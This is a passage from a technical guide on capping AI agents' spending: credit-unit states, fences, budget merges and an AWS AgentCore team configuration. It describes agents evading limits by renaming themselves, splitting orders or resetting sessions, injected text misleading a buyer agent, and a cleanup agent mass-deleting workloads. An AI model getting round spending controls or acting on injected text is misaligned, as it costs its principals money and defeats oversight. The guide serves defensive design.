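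The budgets the coordinator handed out never added up to more than two payments, so Agent Contracts' rule would have allowed every step. Each decision also looked reasonable at the time. If each payment was $50, the team has spent $150 of a $100 budget, but the coordinator has recorded only $100.

The mistake is in step 3. The coordinator treated the lack of a reply as proof that A hadn't paid.

### The six states of a unit of credit

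Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating a budget as a collection of units, such as cents, each of which is in exactly one state:

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent can spend the unit | The agent reserves it or passes it on |
| In transit | The unit is moving to another agent, and neither agent can spend it | It becomes available to one of them |
| Reserved | An agent has set it aside for a payment that nobody has sent yet | The payment goes ahead, or the unit becomes available again |
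| Quarantined | The payment may have happened, but nobody knows yet | Evidence settles the matter, or an operator gives the unit up |
| Committed | A receipt confirms that the payment used the unit | Nothing |
| Forfeited | An operator has given the unit up because nobody could establish the outcome | Nothing |

The six amounts always add up to the original grant:

**available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = amount first granted**

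Because the amounts must add up to the full grant, an operator can tell money that agents can still use from money that the system has lost to uncertainty. A rule that only required spending to stay within the grant would hold even if half the money were stuck.

In the example with three payments, A's unit would go from available to reserved to quarantined. It would still be quarantined when the coordinator stopped waiting, so B would have no second unit to spend. When A's payment finally went through, its unit would become committed, and the total would be two.

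The system moves a unit into quarantine before it sends the payment request. If the program crashes between those two steps, the unit gets stuck even though no payment went out. The opposite order would be worse because a crash could leave a real payment with no unit set aside for it. Reserved and quarantined are separate states because the system can treat them differently after a crash. It can safely release a reserved unit if its records prove that the request never became ready to send, but it can't do that for a quarantined unit.

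A payment may cost less than the agent reserved. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent reserves $10.00 and three calls, and the receipt shows a charge of $7.30 and one call. The system commits those amounts and returns $2.70 and two calls. Nothing changes if the same receipt arrives again, but if a different receipt for the same payment shows $8.20, the system rejects it and someone has to investigate.

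A transfer between two agents needs similar care, because the message that confirms it can also get lost. Each transfer has its own ID, and either the receiver accepts it or the sender cancels it, but not both. If the sender resends a transfer that the receiver has already accepted, the receiver recognizes the ID and doesn't add the money again.

### Why waiting longer doesn't justify a refund

The coordinator can't tell whether A's payment request was lost or only the reply. A refund is correct if the request was lost, but leads to overspending if only the reply was lost.

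A longer wait makes late payments rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the team will stay within its cap, because a message can always take longer than the coordinator expects. Waiting an hour instead of a minute may still be good enough for purchases of half a cent.

A refund is safe only if the gateway that handles the payment confirms that it never accepted the request and refuses the request if it arrives later. Zhu and Wang call this refusal a fence. Each budget has a generation number, which the coordinator raises when it replaces a lost worker. The gateway then rejects any new request that carries the old number.

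The fence that blocks an old worker from paying has to be at the gateway. If the coordinator updates only its own records, the old worker may come back online and pay with credentials that still work. Even a fence at the gateway isn't enough by itself, because a payment that the gateway accepted before the fence took effect can still go through.

Two common safeguards don't solve the problem either. A unique token for each payment request, like the one in AgentCore, stops the same payment from going through twice. But A's late payment and B's extra payment are separate purchases with separate tokens, so neither is blocked. The coordinator could also ask a seller for a refund, but the seller may refuse or charge a fee, and the team will already have exceeded its budget.

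Because of this caution, money can stay in quarantine indefinitely. An operator can eventually forfeit it, which ends the quarantine without making the money available again. If a receipt arrives later, the system adds it to the record but leaves the money forfeited. A faulty or malicious worker can also tie up its whole share by starting payments and never resolving them, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each worker can reserve.

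Quarantine is worth having even for agents that share one counter, since a reply from a seller can go missing there too.

### Two branches that join

A coordinator might ask two agents to research suppliers and then have a reviewer combine their findings. If both agents report a balance of $20, they may be referring to the same $20. In that case, adding the balances would give the reviewer a total of $40 when only $20 is available.

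Zhu and Wang avoid this by giving every unit an identity, much as banknotes have serial numbers. A $20 budget counted in cents would have units numbered 1 to 2,000. If one agent holds units 1 to 1,200 and the other holds 1,201 to 2,000, the system can merge their shares into one $20 budget. If both agents report units 1 to 2,000, their budgets overlap and the system does not merge them.

The merge uses up both old budgets as it creates the new one, so nobody can spend the old ones afterwards. Both have to be current, since an agent may still hold a record of money it has already returned. Money tied to an unfinished payment can't be merged. If separate databases hold the two budgets, the agents first have to transfer them to the same database.

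The reviewer doesn't need to hold any of this money to read the research. Passing on results doesn't transfer any budget, so a reviewer that receives work from ten agents gets no money unless someone transfers it separately.

### Why a shared unit can't stay spendable on both sides

Suppose two agents both know that one unit of the budget is left, nobody has assigned it to either of them, and the connection between them breaks. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can let both agents keep working in this situation and also guarantee the cap.

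1. If only A receives a request to spend the unit, A has to approve it. Otherwise the unit wasn't really spendable on A's side.
2. If only B receives a request, B has to approve it for the same reason.
3. Now suppose both receive a request. A can't tell this situation from the one in step 1, because it can't hear from B, so it approves.
4. B can't tell this situation from the one in step 2, so it approves too.
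5. The agents have made two payments with one unit.

Choosing at random doesn't help, since both agents may still approve. Comparing records after the connection returns doesn't reveal the double payment, because each agent's copy of the balance has gone from one to zero, so the two copies agree and look correct.

So at least one side must be unable to spend the unit. If the coordinator assigned it to A before the break, A can keep working while B waits. If the agents use a shared counter, only the side that can still reach it can spend. The main argument for separate budgets, despite the money they leave unused, is that they are the only way for agents on both sides to keep paying during a break.

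The idea comes from databases, where it is called escrow, a word that means something different in payments. As Zhu and Wang explain, the Escrow Transactional Method lets several operations change the same number at once by first setting aside enough for each, so that together they can't push the number past its limit. Later work on "bounded counters" gave each copy of a database its own share of the right to subtract. For example, a theatre with 100 tickets and two sales offices could give each office 50. Both offices could then keep selling if the connection between them failed, without selling more than 100 tickets in total.

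Zhu and Wang don't claim to have invented any of this, but they add two things for agents that spend money. They keep track of units as tasks split and rejoin, and they tie each unit to a particular outside payment whose result may be unknown. A ticket database can confirm that it has recorded a sale, but an agent may not be able to tell whether a seller has charged it.

### Model checks and forced crashes

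The general result rests on written proofs. To look for mistakes, Zhu and Wang also used a model checker, a program that works through every state a small version of the system can reach. Their main model had two units and two agents that could pay, crash, restart and lose replies. The checker went through all 16,592 distinct states without finding a violation. It also found none in a second model, which covered splitting and joining budgets and had four units and 21 states.

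They then broke the rules on purpose. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the checker found a failure within four steps. When they let old records count as current budgets and removed the check for overlaps, four units became eight within six states. The second test removed two protections at once, so it doesn't show what each contributes.

The crash tests used real programs: one process kept the budget and another acted as the payment gateway, each with its own database. The researchers ran ten scenarios and killed a process nine times, at moments such as just before and just after the system saved a reservation. A separate program checked the records and found no violation in any of the ten scenarios, but it did catch the version that gave refunds after a timeout.

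These results are good evidence that the basic design works, but they cover a small system. The crash tests didn't include transfers between databases or joins, which only the models covered. They also used no language models or real sellers. Most requests took about ten milliseconds, which would add little to the time of a model call, but the tests ran on one computer. Zhu and Wang work for Accentrust, a company that develops software for controlling agents. They haven't published the test code, so other researchers can't yet repeat the work.

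### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs hold only if several other parts of the system behave as expected:

- The databases keep what they have saved after a crash, and they save each change completely or not at all.
- Every payment goes through the gateway.
- The gateway treats a repeated request as the same payment, refuses old generations and can report what happened to any request.
- No payment can cost more than the agent reserved for it.
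- Receipts, and confirmations that no payment took place, are genuine and complete.

Under these conditions, an attacker who controls the databases or the gateway can break the cap, but one who controls only the agents can't, because the agents never determine what counts as spent.

Many sellers won't meet the conditions on the gateway. If a seller issues receipts but can't confirm that a payment *didn't* happen, the cap still holds, but money may stay in quarantine permanently. If the only record of a cost is the agent's own report, the system can keep its internal accounts consistent but can't ensure that they match the bill. Before giving agents a large budget, a company that wants the full guarantee should therefore check whether its payment provider can look up an old request and block it.

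The guarantee also covers each grant separately. If a company issues two grants of $100 when it meant to allow $100 in total, its agents can spend $200 and the accounts for each grant will still balance.

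## Setting both limits for a team of agents

Suppose a user wants a small team of agents to study a market and buy some supplies, and gives them $100 to spend within 60 minutes. AWS's sample payment session uses the same figures. Heurist AI, a software company, already offers something similar with one agent. According to Verdict's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to enable USDC micropayments for AI agents*, its customers set a budget for a piece of financial research, and the agent buys current data and news within that budget.

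In this team, a coordinator hands out the work but can't pay for anything. A researcher has $20 for data. A buyer has $70 for purchases from approved vendors and can spend no more than $40 in one call. A reviewer reads the results and approves purchases but has no budget. The last $10 stays in reserve.

These amounts are only an example. AWS has published general advice on budgets for agents, and Sachin Malhotra, who works on testing and release systems at Anthropic, gives some in the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). Neither sets out a configuration for a whole team.

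### Permissions, caps and expiry times

| Agent | What it may do | Payment cap | Largest single payment | Permission ends | Model-cost cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Assign work, read results | $0 | None | Minute 60 | $3 |
| Researcher | Search, buy from listed data services | $20 | No separate limit | Minute 30 | $5 |
| Buyer | Pay approved vendors | $70 | $40 | Minute 50 | $2 |
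| Reviewer | Read results, approve purchases | $0 | None | Minute 55 | $2 |
| Reserve | Nothing until a person releases it | $10 | None | Minute 60 | None |

The payment caps and the reserve add up to exactly $100. The model-cost caps come to another $12, which the developer pays.

Under attenuation, an agent can pass on only authority that it has. The coordinator has no authority over money, so it can't give the buyer permission to pay. The application therefore derives the researcher's and buyer's permissions directly from the user's grant, and the coordinator only assigns their tasks.

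The buyer's rule could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTarget___pay_vendor",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"team-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "buyer" &&
  context.input.amount <= 4000 &&
  ["vendor-17", "vendor-22"].contains(context.input.vendor)
};
```

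The payment tool looks up each vendor's wallet address in a list that only the operator can change. The tool also holds the payment credentials. If the buyer held them, it could contact AgentCore payments directly, and the service would check only the $70 cap and the time.

With AWS's sample role for paying, the researcher's tool could also spend from the buyer's session. Each payment session belongs to a resource called a payment manager, so the operator can prevent this by creating a separate manager for each of the two agents and naming only that agent's manager in its tool's role.

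A payment session has no setting for a parent session, so the application must calculate each expiry time itself. A session's time limit runs from the moment the application creates it. If the application opened the buyer's session at minute 20 and gave it 50 minutes, the session would last until minute 70, ten minutes after the user's grant ended. It should set 30 minutes instead. Because sessions have a 15-minute minimum, any session that starts after minute 45 outlasts the grant unless the application deletes it at minute 60.

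The simplest way to end an agent's other permissions on time is to give it a login token that expires at the minute listed in the table.

### Capping model costs separately

A payment session doesn't count the tokens that run the agents. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway in December 2026 to control token costs. The gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks that budget before a request reaches the model. The developer could register each of the four agents as a separate application, with its own budget.

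ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) notes that companies can set higher limits for some jobs than for others. It also reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped its users' AI spending.

By default, AWS's harness, its ready-made software for running an agent, stops each run after 75 cycles of reasoning and action or after one hour. It sets no default token limit, so the developer has to add one. A researcher that made one two-cent purchase per cycle would stop after 75 purchases, or $1.50. But the limit on cycles is no substitute for a spending cap, because the coordinator could start the researcher again and an agent may buy several things in one cycle.

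### Three faults

| Fault | What limits the loss | Most the team can lose in payments |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps repeating a $0.02 purchase | The $20 cap, after 1,000 purchases | $20 |
| Injected text misleads the buyer | The vendor list, the $40 limit and the $70 cap | $70, and only to approved vendors |
| The buyer crashes during a $40 payment | The application holds the $40 until it knows the outcome | $40 |

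The researcher would spend its $20 in just under 17 minutes if it made one purchase a second. If it made one every two seconds, its session would expire first, after 900 purchases totaling $18. If all the agents shared a single $100 session, the researcher, looping at the faster rate, could spend $72 in the hour and leave $28, too little for one of the buyer's larger orders.

The misled buyer needs at least two payments to use up its budget, such as one of $40 and one of $30. The attacker gets the money only if they control an approved vendor's account. Otherwise the company has bought $70 of things it doesn't need from a real supplier, which may take them back. The reviewer might stop the purchase, but we shouldn't assume that when estimating the worst case, because the reviewer is also a language model and the same text may mislead it if it reads the same invoice.

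The crash is harder to handle. Suppose the $40 payment is the buyer's first, and the buyer fails before it gets a reply. The application has to treat the $40 as spent, which leaves $30. If the payment went through and the goods never arrive, the team has lost $40. If the payment didn't go through, the team still has the $40 but can't use it until someone confirms that the payment failed.

Opening a new $70 session for a replacement buyer would leave the old session valid, so the two together could pay out $140, more than the user's whole grant. It is safer to delete the old session, look up the payment in the logs, and then open a session for only the money that is certainly left. The replacement would get $30, or $40 if a person released the reserve, which is enough for one more payment of the largest size. Developers should test beforehand whether deleting a session also stops a payment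 that AgentCore has already started.

The application should save each payment's unique token outside the buyer's program before the request goes out. A replacement buyer needs that token to retry safely, because AgentCore would treat a retry without it as a new purchase.

Even if all three faults happened in one task, the team couldn't pay out more than $90. Any spending caused by the crash or the misled buyer comes out of the same $70, and no agent can spend the reserve. If the user puts only $100 in the wallet, a bug in the application can't cost more than $100.

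### Who issues session identifiers and tops up budgets

The application, not the agents, should create the payment sessions and choose the policy session IDs. Malhotra explains that if an agent can state its own name, it can use up the allowance for "Sachin", then call itself "Sachin two" and get another. At Anthropic, a proxy next to each agent session prevents this by stamping every outgoing call with an identity that the agent can't edit. Jobs that the agent starts on a computing cluster, and any jobs those start, inherit the stamp and count against the same limits.

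Two AWS fields that look like identities are unsafe to base limits on. The agent name on a payment session is only for monitoring, according to AWS's *create_payment_session*. AWS also warns that AgentCore Runtime doesn't verify the user ID in one of its request headers, and tells developers to take the ID from the caller's login. In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

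AWS lists one policy session ID per task as an option for multi-step work. That suits this team better than one ID per conversation, because the user's grant also covers one task.

A rule that lets the buyer pay only after the reviewer approves could block every payment. If the two agents log in separately and call the gateway directly, their histories stay separate even when they send the same ID, so the approval would never appear in the buyer's history. If both agents run on Runtime within one user's request, AWS carries that user's identity from step to step, which should give them a shared history. A simpler solution is for the payment tool to look up approvals in its own database.

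The coordinator may ask for more money but can't add it, because AWS doesn't let the agents that pay create sessions. AWS's *Observability with Amazon CloudWatch* lists the session operations as create, get, list and delete. None of them raises an existing cap, so a top-up requires another session. If the researcher has $1 left and gets $5 from the reserve, it has two separate budgets and can't make a $6 purchase from either.

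*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' spending, requires biometric confirmation from the user before a spending limit goes up. The same check would suit the $10 reserve, since the user would have to confirm only a few times an hour.

### Choosing the size of a cap

AWS recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves itself. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* is more specific about alerts. It advises collecting two to four weeks of data, then setting a warning at two standard deviations from the average and a critical alert at three. (The standard deviation measures how much costs usually vary.)

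The same records can help set a cap, although AWS doesn't give a formula for that. Suppose 100 past research tasks cost $8 on average, with a standard deviation of $3. The warning would go out at $14 and the critical alert at $17. With a $20 cap, a person would get both alerts before the agent had to stop.

Averages can mislead when a few long tasks cost much more than the rest, so it helps to look at the expensive ones separately. If five of the 100 tasks legitimately cost between $12 and $18, a $12 cap would interrupt all five. It would save $8 compared with a $20 cap each time the researcher got stuck in a loop. With one such loop in 100 tasks, the lower cap would be worthwhile only if each interruption cost less than $1.60. Having a person read a request and approve more money will usually cost more than that.

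The buyer's cap also has to allow for a payment that gets stuck. If a typical task needs about $30 of supplies, a $70 cap still covers them after the application puts $40 on hold for it.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, each task and each day, with checks before the agent spends. The $100 grant covers one task, so a user who starts six tasks in a day has approved $600. AWS's guide tells developers to enforce the budgets with Cedar policies, but even a Dogwood total would cover only one task, because this team starts a new policy session for each one. The application therefore has to keep the daily total.

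### When a limit should refill

A cleanup agent at Anthropic deleted about 200 workloads, some of them long training jobs, in 90 seconds. One step in its program had produced an empty result, which removed the filter that selected what to delete. Malhotra says the agent was using his login token, so it had permission for every deletion.

A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour for each type of resource and each namespace (a separate area of the cluster). The allowance renews automatically, so routine cleanup can continue without approval. People can bypass the cap in unusual cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the original loop after a few tens of deletions.

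A refilling limit suits routine work with no end date, because a fixed total would eventually run out even if nothing went wrong. It would suit the researcher's $20 budget poorly, because if that budget refilled every hour, a researcher that someone forgot to stop could spend $480 a day.

The team can still use refilling limits inside its fixed caps. A limit of 100 data purchases in any hour would stop the looping researcher after $2 at most. The coordinator needs such a limit even more, because it can assign tasks and send messages without spending anything, so no payment cap would stop it.

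AWS also recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its budget. Suppose the looping researcher buys once a second until it has spent $16, and then once every ten seconds. It would have spent $18 when its session expired. This saves only $2, but it gives a person more than 16 minutes to respond to an alert at $16, instead of about three.

### What to tell an agent after a refusal

When an agent at Anthropic exceeds a rate limit, the refusal includes the relevant count, so the agent can see it has reached a limit. An agent that gets only an error code may assume the tool is broken and keep trying.

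For this team, refusal messages should also include whether waiting would help and who can change the limit. The buyer with $30 left might receive this message: "Refused. This payment is $40 and the budget has $30 left. The budget doesn't refill. Don't retry. Report this to the coordinator."

Too much detail in a message can help an agent get around a rule. If the message gives the limit as $40 per payment, the buyer may split a $60 order into two. The $70 cap still limits the total. A threshold for human approval has no such protection, so a payment above it should go straight to the person, without telling the agent the threshold.

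Written instructions can reduce the number of refused calls but can't replace the check. Malhotra reports that a sentence of advice in an agent's context file works about 80% of the time.

A 409 error needs different treatment. If an operator changes a Dogwood rule during a task, the next request in the old policy session fails with this status code. AWS's remedy is to start a new session. The application should decide whether to do that, because an agent that could start a new session could also reset its own totals.

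### When a person has to approve

Malhotra recommends an "undo test" for deciding which actions need approval. If the agent can reverse an action by itself and the damage from a mistake would be acceptable, the action goes ahead and the system logs it. Otherwise someone else has to approve it. For example, an agent may turn on a new feature for test users, watch for bug reports and turn it off again, but it can't release the feature to everyone.

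Read strictly, this test would require approval for every two-cent data purchase, because the agent can't take back a stablecoin payment. A cap offers a reasonable exception, since it limits the loss from all the small purchases together. A person would then approve only these actions:

- adding a vendor or data service to an approved list
- making the first payment to a new vendor
- releasing money from the reserve
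- sending files outside the company or signing a contract, whatever the cost

The first-payment rule is one of eight checks in Wang's system. The others cover the amount, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of call, the wallet's minimum balance and the budget. If a payment fails any of them, the system asks the user to approve it.

Malhotra also distinguishes mistakes that are easy to notice from those that are not. If an agent wrongly turns a software test back on, the build fails and someone notices. If it wrongly turns a test off, every check may pass while a bug reaches users. The agent is therefore allowed to turn tests on, but only a person is allowed to turn them off.

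The same reasoning applies to the team's reviewer. If it wrongly blocks a purchase, the work stops and someone asks why, but nobody may notice a wrong approval until they read the accounts. The reviewer can safely block any purchase by itself, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's for the actions in the list.

AWS also recommends a cost review before deploying changes likely to raise costs, such as a more expensive model or new tools.

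### Trying the rules in log-only mode

According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the key figure in a log-only trial is `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, the number of requests where the new policy would have changed the decision. If it stays at zero, enforcing the policy shouldn't block current traffic. AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of data when choosing a threshold.

A count of zero doesn't prove that a policy works, since a forbid rule with a misspelled tool name would also leave the count at zero. The operator should send a few calls that the rule is meant to refuse and check that the count rises.

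A new team can't test its rules one at a time in this way. AgentCore compares each log-only policy with the active ones, but not with other log-only policies. If all the team's permits are log-only, the gateway refuses every call because no active permit matches. The operator can put the whole policy engine in log-only mode instead, but then no policy blocks payments, so the wallet should hold only a few dollars during the trial.

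Payment sessions have no log-only setting, so a $20 cap applies from the start. Developers can test a cap by checking how many past tasks would have exceeded it. They should switch on new Dogwood rules between tasks so the change doesn't interrupt a task.

### What to monitor

AgentCore records the amount, the merchant and the remaining budget for each payment, and counts active sessions and failed payments. Each of this team's tasks should have two sessions, so a third means that someone topped up a budget or replaced a worker, or that the application made a mistake.

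AWS suggests starting with alerts at three times the usual rate of tool calls, five times the average tokens per session and twice the usual cost of a job done by several agents. If the researcher normally makes 50 two-cent purchases per task, an alert at 150 would go out after it had spent $3 of its $20. The alert has to reach someone within minutes, because an agent stuck in a fast loop could spend the rest before a daily report came out.

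Alerts on totals can also reveal waste that is hidden when each action is viewed alone. At Anthropic, one agent opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. One morning the number of investigations jumped, triggering an alert to the engineer on call. Each looked reasonable, but dozens of the jobs had failed because of the same infrastructure fault. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause first, and it then opened fewer redundant investigations. A researcher could waste money in the same way by buying similar data for several related questions.

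### Delay and unfinished work

In its 2025 announcement of the policy service, Amazon said checks take "milliseconds" but gave no exact figures. AWS hasn't published typical times for Dogwood rules either, although operators can measure their own with the `TemporalLatency` metric. The Paypers' *AWS launches AgentCore Payments with Stripe and Coinbase* reports that payments settle in about 200 milliseconds on the Base network. At that speed, settling 1,000 purchases one after another would take three minutes and 20 seconds.

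There is less evidence on wrongful refusals and unfinished tasks. Muruaga measured how many tasks agents finished under a permission system, and Ye and Tan measured how many problems agents solved under token limits, but neither study included a cap on payments.

Wang sets a target of blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate requests and adding less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction. For a researcher agent that makes 50 purchases per task, 5% would mean two or three interruptions. Both targets are hypotheses that Wang hasn't yet tested.

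No one has published a test of a team of agents under both an access policy and payment caps, so it is unknown how many legitimate purchases a configuration like this one would refuse or how many tasks it would leave unfinished. A company could start to find out by counting the refusals that a person later overturns and the tasks that stop because an agent runs out of money or time.
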